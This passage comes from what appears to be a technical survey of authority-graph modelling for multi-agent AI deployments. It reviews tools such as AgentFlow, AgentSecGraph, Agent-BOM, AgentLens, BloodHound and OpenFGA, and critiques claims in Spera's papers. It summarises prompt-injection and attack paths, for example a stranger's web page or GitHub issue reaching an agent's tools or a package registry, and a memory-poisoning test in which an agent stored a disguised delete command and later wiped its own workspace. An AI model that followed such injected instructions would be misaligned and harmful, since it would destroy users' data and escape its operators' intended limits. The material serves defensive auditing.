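If the graph has only ordinary edges, checking each agent separately is enough, because anything a group of agents can reach is something one of its members can reach alone. Conjunctive rules break this property, as T and C show once R has its own cache.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses three nodes to prove that two agents can be safe separately but unsafe together. One agent has capability u₁ and the other has u₂, which produce a forbidden capability f only in combination. The paper acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of this effect, and presents its contribution as a formal treatment for AI agents. It uses the same counter algorithm and O(n + mk) bound as above.

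The paper also argues that an ordinary graph cannot represent this failure, but concedes that one with auxiliary nodes for the conjunctions can. The rule for M could become a node N with edges from B and L and an edge to M. The search program must still reach both B and L before continuing from N. Breadth-first search would continue to M after reaching either one, so the result depends on how the search treats N.

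The modeller can run one search from all the agents that the same attacker might direct, instead of checking every group of them. Adding an agent never makes the closure smaller, so if that search doesn't reach P, no smaller group among them does either. Checking every group would be slow, because 20 agents form more than a million groups.

Both papers have a single author, who works at the company Minerva CQ. *Safety is Non-Compositional* states that a provisional patent covers its methods. Its closure results are standard and easy to verify, but several of its other claims fail when checked.

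The closure's growth is not submodular, because a capability can add more nodes when the agent already has others. In the three-node example, adding u₂ to an empty set gains only u₂, while adding it to u₁ gains both u₂ and f. In the worked deployment without W → R, C adds four nodes to an empty start but ten when T is already there, raising the total from 6 to 16.

Spera uses submodularity to guarantee that choosing capabilities one at a time, always taking the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible result. Without submodularity, the guarantee fails. Suppose u₁ and u₂ open 100 further nodes, but only together, while a and b each open one. With two choices, the method picks a and b and reaches four nodes, while u₁ and u₂ would reach 102. An auditor who ranked capabilities this way would overlook the dangerous pair, u₁ and u₂.

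Another doubtful claim concerns minimal unsafe sets. A set is minimal and unsafe if it reaches something forbidden but no longer does when any one member is removed. To test a set for this property, the program runs once from the whole set and once from the set without each member in turn. For {T, C}, that means one run from both agents, one from T and one from C. A set of s members takes s + 1 runs, each linear in the size of the graph. Spera states that this test is coNP-complete, which would mean that a fast method is unlikely to exist. Since the method above is fast, the claim could be true only if P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

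Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be hard, though, because there may be many. In the worked deployment without W → R, seven nodes reach P by themselves (O, M, F, R, Q, Kp and P). Any of T, I, Ki and L can also supply the label, and any of C, HC, Kr and B can supply the change, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs and 23 minimal sets in all. If a rule had 20 conditions and either of two unrelated nodes could supply each condition, there would be at least 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal sets.

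The paper's main practical proposal, a "safe audit surface", is supposed to show everything an agent could safely acquire. Its proof relies on a lemma that every safe first acquisition supplies the only condition that some rule still lacks. The three-node example contradicts this lemma too, because an agent that starts with nothing can safely acquire u₁ first, even though the only rule lacks two conditions at the start.

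Spera also measured how often conjunctions occur in the work of tool-using agents, using 900 trajectories (records of the tool calls made during a task) from two public benchmarks. Conjunctive dependencies appeared in 42.6% of the trajectories (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the sample by hand, and their agreement was substantial. The paper lists results from two further benchmarks as pending.

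These dependencies describe how tasks fit together. Booking a flight, for example, needs both a price and a visa check. They suggest that conjunctions are common enough that a graph tool should support them, but they don't show how many deployments have an unsafe one. The Datalog paper also attributes the 42.6% to sessions in a telecoms deployment with 12 capabilities, which does not match the benchmarks in the other paper. The figure needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

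### Updating the result after a change

If the closure already contains all of a new rule's conditions, the program only has to add the rule's result and continue the search from there. Otherwise the closure doesn't change.

Removing a rule takes more care than adding one, because a node may lose one route and keep another. Suppose the search starts from T and C with all 17 rules in place, and somebody then removes W → R. R, Q, Kp and P had all entered the closure through the cache, but a program that just deleted them would wrongly report that the registry was safe, because R can still load F from the main branch. A method called delete and re-derive avoids this error by first deleting everything that may have depended on the removed rule, then restoring whatever the remaining rules still produce. Here it restores all four nodes, and the pair's total stays at 16.

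Spera applies this method to the audit surface and shows that it takes much less computation than recalculating the whole surface when a change affects few nodes. A full recalculation needs a separate closure for each candidate capability. For a single closure, the paper's bound on the computation for an update is no lower than the computation needed to start again. A team that checks a few agents before each release can therefore just rerun the search from the direct rules.

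### Agents that do not exist yet

When an orchestrator can start any number of subagents, one summary node can represent all the subagents that share a template, meaning the same prompt, tools and kind of credential.

The summary node is sound, meaning that it omits no real path, if it has every edge that any subagent from the template could have. In any sequence of steps that could happen in the running deployment, replacing each subagent's name with its template's name makes every step match a rule in the summary graph. So if a real subagent can reach P in that sequence, the summary node reaches P too, no matter how many subagents there are.

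The graph must include everything a parent agent can pass to a subagent when starting it. If the parent can choose the subagent's tools at run time, the summary node needs an edge to every tool the parent could choose. A subagent that starts others of the same kind adds only an edge from the summary node to itself, which doesn't change what the subagents can reach.

Rules that require two different parties need rewriting. Suppose a change enters the main branch after two subagents, S₁ and S₂, approve it. Both subagents become S in the summary graph, so the rule should become S → M. If the modeller still requires two distinct nodes, S alone can never satisfy the rule, and the graph doesn't show that two copies of one agent could approve the change.

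Summary nodes also create false paths, because they combine what separate subagents can do. Suppose that an orchestrator starts one subagent for each of ten customers. Each subagent reads its own customer's messages and holds only that customer's token:

```
Real deployment                     Summary graph

messages 1  --> S1  --> token 1     messages 1  --+       +--> token 1
messages 2  --> S2  --> token 2     messages 2  --+-> S --+--> token 2
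   ...                                 ...        |       |      ...
messages 10 --> S10 --> token 10    messages 10 --+       +--> token 10
```

There are ten real connections from a customer's messages to a token, but the summary graph shows 10 × 10 = 100, so 90 are false. An engineer who used this graph to check whether one customer can reach another's data would get "yes" for every pair, even if the software isolates the customers perfectly.

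The modeller can avoid this by drawing one customer's subagent separately and using the summary node for the other nine. The graph then shows whether that customer can reach anyone else's token. If all ten subagents have the same setup, the answer applies to each. But if they share a memory store or a cache, the graph also needs edges through that resource, and the path between customers may be real.

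Subagents that start in different ways still need separate summary nodes, just as timed runs and runs that a stranger's comment starts do.

### Authority that only grows

Every method in this section assumes that a party never loses what it has reached. The result therefore covers everything a party could do at any time during the deployment, even if the party could never do all of it at once.

Expiry has no effect on the closure. Suppose that C's token Kr expires on Monday evening and T can attach the approval label only from Tuesday. The graph still shows that C and T together can change the main branch. This is correct, because a change that C wrote on Monday is still in the feature branch on Tuesday. But the graph would wrongly show that a payment is possible if the payment needs two valid tokens at once and the first always expires before anyone issues the second.

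After a revocation, the modeller can delete the rule and run the search again, but starting from the agent alone would leave out what the agent has already done. If C wrote to the feature branch before somebody revoked Kr, the new search should start from both C and B, even though the rule Kr → B has been deleted. With T as a third starting node, the search still reaches the main branch. The modeller can remove B from the starting nodes only after somebody has checked or discarded the earlier change.

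One-time approvals are harder to represent because a node in the closure, once reached, remains available to any number of rules. If one approval can authorise either a merge or a payment, but not both, the graph still shows both as reachable. Spera contrasts this with Petri nets, a model that can represent single-use approvals because each step can use up its inputs. However, deciding what a Petri net can reach is far harder in general.

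Defining an approval node more precisely often removes the false path. If the hosting service removes the approval label after every new commit, the node should mean "approval of a version that C has chosen", so a reviewer's approval of a different version does not count. If the label stays on after new commits, C can use an old approval for a new change, so the approval node must count as reached.

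Spera notes that the equivalence with Datalog does not directly cover revocable capabilities or conditions that become false when a party gains something, such as "no hold label is present". Treating such a condition as fixed can hide a real path. Suppose a release job publishes the main branch unless the branch carries a hold label. A modeller who sees the label in place might leave out the path to the registry, although an agent that can remove labels could open it. The safe choice is to ignore the hold and draw a plain edge from the branch to the job. A more exact graph would have a node for "hold removed", with an edge from every credential that can remove the label, and a rule that the job requires both this node and the branch.

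## Recovering the graph from code and configuration

The worked deployment came with its 17 rules, but in a real project an engineer first has to find the rules, which are scattered across program code, settings pages and outside services.

### What each source shows

The table lists the main sources an engineer can read before release. A cloud role is a named set of permissions in a cloud service, and a workflow file describes an automated job. The last column shows where each rule in the worked deployment would come from.

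| Source | What it yields | What it hides | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework source code | Agents, their tools, handoffs and shared memory | Tools chosen at run time, and the credentials behind each tool | O → T, O → C, T → I, T → HT, C → HC, R → Q |
| Agent and tool-server configuration | Tool bindings, names of credentials, and the instruction files each agent loads | What each credential permits | I → Ki, Q → Kp, HC → Kr, F → R |
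| Cloud roles and token permissions | Edges from an identity or credential to the resources it can use | Which agents can use the identity, and who reads the resource afterwards | Ki → L, Kr → B, Kp → P |
| Workflow files | Jobs, their triggers, and the secrets and stored files they use | Access that every job has by default | HT → W, W → R |
| Repository rules and contents | Branches, required approvals, and the files on each branch | Whether the approver is independent of the author | {B and L} → M, M → F |

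T's path to the package registry, T → HT → W → R → Q → Kp → P, depends on four of these five sources. Adding them one at a time gives:

| Sources read so far | Nodes T reaches | Reaches P? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework source code | 3 | No |
| and configuration | 4 | No |
| and token permissions | 5 | No |
| and workflow files | 10 | Yes |
| and repository rules | 10 | Yes |

An engineer who skipped any one of the first four would conclude that T can't publish. The repository rules start to matter when R gets its own cache, because T and C can then publish together through the main branch.

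The edge HT → W is probably the easiest to miss, because a workflow file may never mention the cache, as at Cline.

Configuration usually includes a credential's name but not its permissions. A tool server's settings might refer to the variable `REPO_TOKEN`, which could hold a read-only token on a developer's laptop and an administrator's token in production. The modeller therefore has to look up the production token's permissions in the code-hosting service.

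One line of configuration can also add many nodes to the graph. According to *@skills* (2026), a Claude Code plugin is a directory that can bundle subagents, hooks and tool servers with skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found skills in nine of them. Some of these agents also look for skills in the user's home directory, which a scan of the project's repository would not cover. Codex automatically installs the tool servers that a skill declares it needs. The modeller has to read the skills as well as the list of tool servers, since a server may be missing from the list until somebody uses the skill.

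A tool server's code can show what its operations do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a scanner that searches a server's code and tool descriptions for signs of capabilities such as running commands or writing files. The scanner can also run the server in a sandbox to check. *Agent Audit* (2026) checks Python agent code and tool-server configuration for exposed credentials and overly broad file access. Both tools report risks rather than an authority graph, but a modeller could turn a finding such as "this tool can write files" into an edge.

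### How AgentFlow builds its graph

Static analysis examines a program without running it. An ordinary static analyser follows function calls, but an agent program may have no line where an agent calls a tool. The developer puts the tool in a list when creating the agent, and the framework calls the tool later if the model outputs a request for it.

Wang and colleagues built AgentFlow to recover these connections from Python programs. They wrote rules for 143 ways of declaring agents, tools, handoffs and similar parts in five frameworks: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain/LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel.

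The example program has two agents. ResearchAgent can search the web and hand its task to OpsAgent, which can send email through a remote tool that requires approval for every call. The agents share a stored session, so OpsAgent can read what ResearchAgent has saved.

AgentFlow first scans the program for constructs it recognises. It then resolves aliases, working out which object each variable name refers to. OpsAgent's tool list contains only the name `send_email`, so AgentFlow traces that name to its definition, where it finds the approval setting. Without this step, the graph might show the agent and the tool but miss the approval between them.

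AgentFlow records its findings as short facts and turns these into edges, first within each agent and then between agents.

| In the program | Facts | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent's tool list includes web search | Call(ResearchAgent, WebSearch) | ResearchAgent → WebSearch |
| ResearchAgent's handoff list names OpsAgent | Transfer(ResearchAgent, OpsAgent) | ResearchAgent → OpsAgent |
| OpsAgent's tool list includes email, which requires approval | Call(OpsAgent, SendEmail), BranchIf(ApprovalPolicy, SendEmail) | OpsAgent → ApprovalPolicy → SendEmail |
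| The run uses a shared session | WriteState(ResearchAgent, ResearchMem) | ResearchAgent → ResearchMem → OpsAgent |

The result is three graphs over the same nodes. The component graph records which prompt, model, tools and memory belong to each agent. The control-flow graph shows where execution can go next, including the handoff and the guarded email call. The data-flow graph shows where information can travel, for example through the session, the handoff message, or a tool's arguments and results.

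A language model decides at run time whether ResearchAgent searches, hands over the task or answers. AgentFlow can't predict that decision, so its graph is an over-approximation that includes every transfer the program permits.

### Turning it into an authority graph

The edges in AgentFlow's component graph have no direction, so a modeller can't search it to find what authority an agent has. Wang and colleagues define an agent's inventory as everything the agent can reach through that graph. Taken literally, this definition puts ResearchAgent's web search in OpsAgent's inventory, although OpsAgent has no handoff back to ResearchAgent. The control-flow and data-flow graphs do have directed edges.

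The approval guard also needs a different form. AgentFlow first stores a guarded step as a triple of agent, policy and target, then splits it into two edges. The split loses information when two steps share a policy. Suppose agent A₁ may send email, agent A₂ may issue refunds, and both need approval under policy g:

```
Triples:   (A1, g, email)    (A2, g, refund)

Edges:     A1 --+       +--> email
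                +--> g -+
           A2 --+       +--> refund
```

The modeller should start from the triples and write each one as a conjunctive rule, such as {A₁ and approval} → email. Starting from the edges suggests that A₁ can issue a refund, which does not follow from the triples.

The starting points need attention too. AgentFlow's main security query looks for prompts whose content may influence the arguments of a sensitive tool. In the example, a stranger's web page could also influence ResearchAgent, through the results of a search. The data-flow graph has an edge for those results, but the query starts only from prompts and instructions. A modeller would need to add the web page as a node and start a search there:

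```
web page --> WebSearch --> ResearchAgent --> OpsAgent
{OpsAgent and approval} --> SendEmail
```

### More edges and better edges

Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with two open-source tools, Repello AI's Agent-Wiz and SplxAI's Agentic Radar, on 60 projects. Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar both parse source code into a tree and look for agents, tools and workflows, but neither recovers data-flow edges.

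| | AgentFlow | Agent-Wiz | Agentic Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects analysed | 59 | 60 | 31 |
| Median nodes per project | 17 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Median edges per project | 28 | 0 | 2 |
| Control-flow edges in total | 639 | 185 | 352 |
| Data-flow edges in total | 1,222 | none | none |

These counts do not show that AgentFlow's edges are correct. A tool that connected every node to every other would report 17 × 16 = 272 edges in a 17-node project, and nearly all of them could be false. Two of the researchers inspected the graphs for errors, but the paper gives no error rate for the edges.

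The medians also understate how well Agentic Radar does on the projects it can handle. The median of 31 whole numbers must be a whole number, so the reported median of 2.5 nodes probably includes the 29 failures as empty graphs. On the projects each tool successfully analysed, Agentic Radar found about 11.4 control-flow edges per project (352/31) and AgentFlow about 10.8 (639/59). The sets of projects differ, so this comparison isn't fair either, but it suggests that AgentFlow's lead comes mostly from failing less often and recovering other kinds of edge.

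The size of the graph also depends on what counts as a node. The same paper reports a median of 208 nodes and 206 edges for the full collection of 5,399 programs. It does not explain why these medians are so much larger than the 17 and 28 above, but the comparison may have counted only broad categories that can be matched across the tools.

The evidence for the security query is better. It produced 4,357 prompt-to-tool findings in 238 of the 5,399 programs (4.4%). Sending something to an outside party was the most common effect, in 129 programs, followed by file access in 74. The share of programs with findings ranged from 1.1% for CrewAI to 18.5% for LlamaIndex. That may partly reflect how well AgentFlow covers each framework, since it models only 15 constructs for CrewAI, the fewest of the five.

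Two of the researchers checked 100 of the findings by hand and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 still had a valid path from the prompt to the tool. The tool was just less dangerous than AgentFlow had assumed:

| Tool at the end of the path | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Reads local files but can't write or delete them | 13 |
| Runs read-only database queries | 7 |
| Works as a restricted calculator | 5 |

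This result is better for an authority graph than 73% sounds, because an edge to a tool that can read local files but not change them is still correct. That edge may matter a great deal if one of the files contains a token.

AgentFlow also missed some risks, which is more worrying. The researchers examined 100 agents that had sensitive tools but no findings, and 9 had a risk that AgentFlow had missed. The causes included tools that a program attaches while it runs and commands hidden inside a project's own wrapper functions. AgentFlow therefore over-approximates only within the constructs it recognises. A path may exist even if AgentFlow finds none, so an engineer can't approve a release on that result alone.

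### Where AgentFlow's graph ends

AgentFlow covers Python programs written with one of the five frameworks. Wang and colleagues exclude finished products such as Claude Code and low-code services such as Dify, in which people assemble agents with little programming. Cline's triage job, which ran Claude from a workflow file, would also fall outside this scope.

Its graph has node types for agents, prompts, models, capabilities, memory and control policies, but none for credentials or execution identities. Its paths therefore end at a sensitive tool, while paths in an authority graph often continue past it. For example, an email tool leads to a mail account, and then to any other agent that reads the messages and may follow them.

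If the worked deployment were a Python program in a supported framework, AgentFlow could probably recover its four agents and four tool bindings, which are 8 of the 17 nodes. It would miss the cache, the branches and the credentials. It could show that R has a publishing tool, but not that T can make R use it.

### Bills of materials for agents

A bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a product. Companies use software bills of materials, for example, to find out which of their products contain a faulty library. Several groups have proposed versions for agents, but most describe a deployment's components in more detail than the connections between them.

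*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent bill of materials that would also cover model weights, prompts and tool servers, but only as a concept, with no working tool or agreed standard. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) generates an inventory of skills in CycloneDX, an existing format that many security products can read. The inventory records each skill's declared permissions and its dependencies on other skills. A skill's code can do more than its declared permissions cover, so they are weak grounds for leaving an edge out of the graph.

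*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that a tool server needs more than the usual entry for an installed package, because its tool names and descriptions directly affect what the agent plans and calls. An authority graph represents this influence as a write-follow edge from the descriptions to the agent.

The inventory in *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) comes closer to recording authority. It has fields for credential scope, approval gates, shared memory and delegation, and a field can be marked as unknown. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents, seven of which combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. They then made 33 changes to the inventories, such as removing an approval gate or adding a tool, and their comparison program identified the type of every change.

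That result shows that the comparison works on accurate inventories. Because the changes were made in the inventories themselves, the test does not show whether anyone would notice and record the same change in a running deployment. Still, a team that keeps its inventory up to date could use it to decide when to recompute the closure.

Wang and colleagues tested three existing AI inventory generators on 100 projects and compared their output with an inventory built from AgentFlow's component graph. Trusera's generator listed 3,615 items, mostly models and software packages, but no agents. Drako's listed agents, prompts and tools without showing which agent had which tool. Cisco's recovered 22 relationships, nearly all between an agent and its model. AgentFlow listed 2,295 items, fewer than Trusera's generator, but recovered 1,008 relationships between them. A modeller can draw edges from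 these relationships, but not from a list that omits which agent can use which tool.

### Security evidence for each operation

Cui's AgentSecGraph builds a small graph around each sensitive operation, such as running a command or deleting a file, instead of one graph for the whole program. It works backwards from the operation to determine whether an agent's input can influence it, and records any checks along the way.

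Cui uses three tools that call the same command function to show why a scanner must check how the agent's input affects the command. In the first tool, the agent's input determines the command. The second overwrites the input with a fixed command, so the agent has no influence over it. The third accepts the input but compares it with a list of allowed commands. A scanner that searches only for the command function would treat all three alike.

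The test covered 67 repositories and 37,542 source files, and took 51 minutes on a laptop. AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations, traced an input to 41% of them, and found a possible guard for 13%. These figures show only what the tool could find, because nobody has a complete list of the correct answers for these repositories.

AgentSecGraph found a source for 84% of the operations that write files, but for only 11% of calls to external tools. Those calls are the most important edges to include in an authority graph because they lead to other systems. Some of them may have no input from an agent, so the 11% figure doesn't measure accuracy.

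AgentSecGraph records a privilege only when it appears in the source code in a form the tool supports. It does not determine which identity a deployed agent uses or what that identity may do. It found no privileges in the 67 repositories, which is the clearest evidence here that source code alone does not supply the edges from credentials to resources.

### Agent-BOM and recorded runs

Li and colleagues build the static layer of their audit graph, Agent-BOM, from code, configuration, prompt templates, tool descriptions and skill definitions. They build the runtime layer from logs and from recording points they added to OpenClaw, the open-source agent they tested. These points captured the full assembled prompt and how the model's output affected later steps.

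An audit starts from a suspicious event, such as a tool call. It traces back to the event's origin and forward to its effect, then applies a rule to decide whether the path was a violation. In one test, an attacker disguised a command for deleting files as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it to long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the command and deleted its own workspace. The graph connected the original message to the deletion through the memory store.

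In Agent-BOM, the edges for reading and writing memory start from recorded events, so the static layer available before a run has a memory store and a deletion tool with no path between them. A modeller working before release would have to read how the agent loads its memories and add the edge from memory to the agent.

Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM on four staged attacks that together covered all ten risks in a widely used list from the security organisation OWASP, and it reconstructed all four attacks. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they do not report how often the rules would flag harmless runs. They also warn that coarse logs lead to an incomplete graph.

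### AgentLens and test runs

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a static graph to decide what to run. Its tool, AgentLens, reads an agent's code and configuration and builds a graph of its components and the calls and data flows between them. It labels the components with known or suspected weaknesses and with guards such as input checks and approval steps. It then searches for paths that lead to sensitive operations from places where an attacker could supply text.

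For each path, a language model writes a test conversation of up to five turns, and AgentLens checks whether the agent does something it shouldn't. In one confirmed case, the coding agent Aider asks the user before it fetches a web address but doesn't check whether the address belongs to an internal system. This flaw would be missing from a graph that treated asking the user as a complete guard.

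AgentLens produced 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in tests on five coding agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code). Twelve of the vulnerabilities have received public identification numbers. The whole process took about 40 minutes per agent. The paper describes parsing the code with a Python package, but Goose is written mainly in Rust, and Cline and Roo-Code mainly in TypeScript, so it is unclear how the graphs for those three were built.

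Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the five agents contain, so the researchers also tested AgentLens on 20 known ones in OpenClaw. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. The language model, Claude Opus 4.6, found no more than two on its own in any of three attempts.

For an authority graph, the unconfirmed paths matter as much as the confirmed ones, because a failed test does not show that a path is impossible. With 44 vulnerabilities from 70 paths, roughly 26 paths have no confirmed violation. When the researchers repeated the tests on Aider five times with the same graph, AgentLens confirmed seven vulnerabilities in some runs and eight in others, so at least one real path failed in some runs. The modeller should keep an unconfirmed path until an engineer finds the software check that blocks it.

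AgentLens covers products that AgentFlow excludes, provided their code is available, but it tests only the agent program. It confirmed eight vulnerabilities in Cline, but the path from a stranger's GitHub issue to Cline's npm package ran outside the agent program, through the project's GitHub jobs and their shared cache.

### What only a run can show

| | Reads | Graph | Test set | Result | Needs a run for |
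|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | Python code in five frameworks | One per program | 5,399 programs | Findings in 238 projects, with 73 of 100 sampled findings confirmed by hand | Nothing |
| AgentSecGraph | Source code, with the best support for Python | One per sensitive operation | 67 repositories | An input traced to 41% of 23,866 operations | Nothing, though Cui reproduced 22 behaviours separately |
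| Agent-BOM | Code, configuration and logs | Static parts joined to recorded events | Four staged attacks on OpenClaw | All four reconstructed | Assembled prompts, actual tool calls, memory use and messages |
| AgentLens | Code, configuration and vulnerability reports | Components with weaknesses and guards | Five coding agents and 20 known OpenClaw vulnerabilities | 44 confirmed in the five agents, and 15 of the 20 found | Whether a suspected path leads to a violation |

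A test run can reveal edges that static analysis missed. If the log shows an agent using a tool that is not in the graph, the modeller should add the edge and find out which setting allowed it. This would help catch tools that a program attaches as it runs, which AgentFlow can miss. The modeller should not remove an edge just because no test used it, since an agent that never used a tool in a hundred tests may still use it when a stranger requests it in a message.

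Reading a system's settings is a better way to learn what an agent's credentials permit than running the agent. A test in which R publishes one package shows that Kp can publish that package, but not whether Kp can publish others or delete old versions. The registry's settings contain that information, and an engineer can read them without starting any agent. Programs called collectors already read such settings for some identity systems. One collector supplies data to BloodHound, a tool for mapping attack paths.

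## What existing graph tools can and cannot answer

Security teams already use BloodHound to find how someone who controls one account could take over others, and its maker, SpecterOps, has begun to add AI agents to it. Three other kinds of tool work out parts of what an agent can reach. Relationship-based authorization systems follow recorded relations between users and resources to decide whether to allow a request. Cloud policy analysers determine what the roles in a cloud account permit, and logic-based attack graphs apply if-then rules to facts about a network.

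The worked deployment is a suitable test for all four. Given its 17 rules, a tool should find that T can publish to P through the build cache. Once R has a separate cache, the tool should find that neither T nor C can publish alone, but that they can together.

### What counts as an edge in BloodHound

BloodHound's edges mean almost the same thing as those of an authority graph. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* defines an edge as traversable if its starting node can take enough control of the ending node to use that node's outgoing edges. For example, the Service Desk group can reset Bob's password, so any member can log in as Bob and use whatever he can use. Non-traversable edges record facts that give no such control by themselves, and the path search ignores them.

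Robbins (2025), in *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples*, requires every edge to point in the direction of access or attack. A membership edge therefore runs from the user to the group, because the user gains the group's privileges but the group gains no control over the user. He also advises modelling the outcome of an authorization decision and omitting the mechanism that produces it. In his example, Bob is an Application Administrator for a whole Entra tenant (one organization's directory). BloodHound stores the role assignment and its scope, then uses them to add a traversable edge from Bob to each application's account, because he can add a login secret to any of them.

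SpecterOps calls this step post-processing, and BloodHound also uses it for rules with several conditions. For instance, extracting a Windows domain's password data with the DCSync technique requires two rights over the domain, GetChanges and GetChangesAll. Neither right is traversable, but BloodHound adds a traversable DCSync edge when a party has both.

The GitHub collector does something similar for protected branches. SpecterOps' *Computed Edges* describes a merge gate, which requires a review or locks the branch, and a push gate, which limits who can push to it. A party can push directly only by passing both. On a branch that requires reviews and restricts pushes, the results are:

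| Role's rights | Merge gate | Push gate | Can push directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Blocked | Blocked | No |
| Write, and push to protected branches | Blocked | Passed | No |
| Write, and bypass branch protection | Passed | Blocked | No |
| Administrator | Passed | Passed | Yes |
| Administrator, with the rules enforced for administrators | Blocked | Passed | No |

In the last row, the administrator can't push but can edit or remove the protection rule. The collector adds a separate traversable edge for this ability, so a path search from the administrator still reaches the branch.

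These calculations use only the rights that one party holds or inherits, and they finish before any path search begins. They are not enough to apply the worked deployment's rule {B and L} → M, because O meets both conditions by directing other agents, and finding that requires a path search.

### The worked deployment in OpenGraph

OpenGraph is BloodHound's format for data about systems that BloodHound does not already cover. A team could use it to enter all 17 nodes. SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Overview* distinguishes generic graphs, which support node searches and database queries, from structured graphs, which also support path searches. A structured graph needs BloodHound 9.0 or later and an installed schema that names each kind of node and edge. In the schema format that SpecterOps documents, a field called `is_traversable` determines whether path searches cross a kind of edge:

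```
"relationship_kinds": [
  { "name": "Deploy_Directs",      "is_traversable": true  },
  { "name": "Deploy_ConditionFor", "is_traversable": false }
]
```

The 16 plain rules become `Deploy_Directs` edges, and B and L each get a `Deploy_ConditionFor` edge to M. A path search then finds T's route to P.

To apply the conjunction, the team must find which nodes reach both B and L. Only O does, so adding one edge, O → M, makes the path search correct from any one starting node. To test T and C together, the team adds a node Z with edges to both. Z also reaches B and L, so it needs an edge Z → M. If T later loses its labelling tool, both extra edges become false, so the team must recalculate them after every change.

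BloodHound may not do this calculation for custom data. SpecterOps' *Analysis Process* lists post-processing stages for Active Directory (Microsoft's directory for Windows networks) and Azure, but none for custom extensions, so the team would apparently have to calculate the edges before uploading the data, as the GitHub collector does.

Limited delegation also needs careful modelling, because either all edges of one kind are traversable or none are. If T may ask R for a build but not for a publication, a traversable edge from T to R wrongly gives T a path to publishing. The modeller has to split R into separate nodes for building and publishing.

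If the schema is missing, the graph is generic and has no path search, so an empty result can make the deployment look safe. Before relying on an empty result, the team should search for a path it knows exists, such as T's route to P.

Other collectors already export data for OpenGraph. AIHound, from the security company Netwrix, scans a developer's workstation for credentials that AI tools have stored. Netwrix's *Exporting AIHound Data to BloodHound CE* lists nine kinds of node, including credentials, tool servers and configuration files. One of its example queries follows at most four edges from a critical credential. T's path to P has six edges, so a query with the same limit would stop at R's publishing tool, Q.

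### The Entra agents extension

On July 28, 2026, SpecterOps announced a BloodHound extension for agents in Microsoft's services. *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) describes it as a preview. SpecterOps sells the product, and its announcements give no figures for missed or false paths.

The extension's most important edge for agents is `AZAgent_ActsAs`, which represents the identity an agent uses for its outgoing actions. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, follows one path from an employee with few privileges. The employee may use a Copilot Studio agent, the agent logs in to other services with its maker's credentials, and the maker has access to a sensitive Azure resource:

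```
employee --> agent --AZAgent_ActsAs--> maker --> Azure resource
```

If the agent accepts callers without a login, the path starts with anyone who has the link.

Shamir's example doesn't show whether the edge covers only the requests that the agent's tools can make. If the edge leads to the maker's whole account, a connection that only reads SharePoint documents would also appear to reach the maker's Azure resources. An engineer would then have to check what the tool can do before treating the path as real.

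The extension also connects each blueprint to the agent identities created from it, and each identity to its service principal, the account that represents an application in Entra. BloodHound already has edges from service principals to Azure roles and resources, so a path can continue from a blueprint into the cloud. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports that Microsoft doesn't allow agent identities to become Global Administrators, but they can become Windows 365 Administrators, who can manage security groups. An agent with that role might therefore reach whatever those groups can access.

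Shamir lists several relationships that the extension leaves out:

| Area | In the graph | Not in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Owners, callers, maker credentials, and the connections and flows an agent uses | Connection sharing |
| Power Automate, Microsoft's service for automated workflows | Flows, the flows they start, and the connections they use | Run-only access to flows, and the link from a connection to its identity |
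| Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications | Projects and account-level roles | Agents, their identities, project-level roles, connections inside projects, and links between agents |

The missing link from a connection to its identity probably matters most for authority. A path that enters a Power Automate flow would apparently stop at the flow's connection, even though that connection may log in with a powerful account.

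SpecterOps leaves these relationships out until it can collect and check them reliably. The extension adds an `AZAgent_ActsAs` edge only after confirming that the agent doesn't use the caller's identity. For Windows networks, BloodHound does the reverse. Robbins explains that it includes remote-login edges even though its collector can't read the firewall rules that might block them. This produces some false paths. Leaving out uncertain edges, as the extension does for agents, makes each reported path more credible but hides some real ones, so an empty result is much weaker evidence that a deployment is safe to release.

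### What OpenFGA decides

OpenFGA is an open-source system for relationship-based authorization. An application queries it to check whether to allow a request. OpenFGA stores facts called tuples, which each name a user, a relation and an object, and uses a model that defines how relations combine. It computes the answer by following the tuples according to the model.

OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* gives permissions to each task instead of permanently to the agent. The developer can also link each task to an agent, and the application then names the calling agent in every check. One line of the model decides whether the call may go ahead:

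```
define can_call: [task] and task from calling_agent
```

In OpenFGA, `and` means intersection, so a task may call a tool only if somebody has granted the task that tool and the calling agent is linked to the task. If an agent that isn't linked to the task tries to use it, OpenFGA refuses the call.

Subagents start with no permissions. The developer can link a subagent to its parent's task, which gives it all of that task's permissions, or create a new task with fewer permissions. A grant can also expire after a set time or number of calls, but the closure from the worked example can't represent expiry.

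A list-objects query returns everything of one type to which a user has a given relation. For T's task, leaving out the check on the calling agent, it would give:

```
list_objects(user = "task:triage", relation = "can_call", type = "tool")

Reply: tool:issue_tool, tool:triage_shell
```

This answer correctly lists the tools T may call. It omits the publishing tool, even though T can publish through the cache, because no tuple records that R runs files T has saved.

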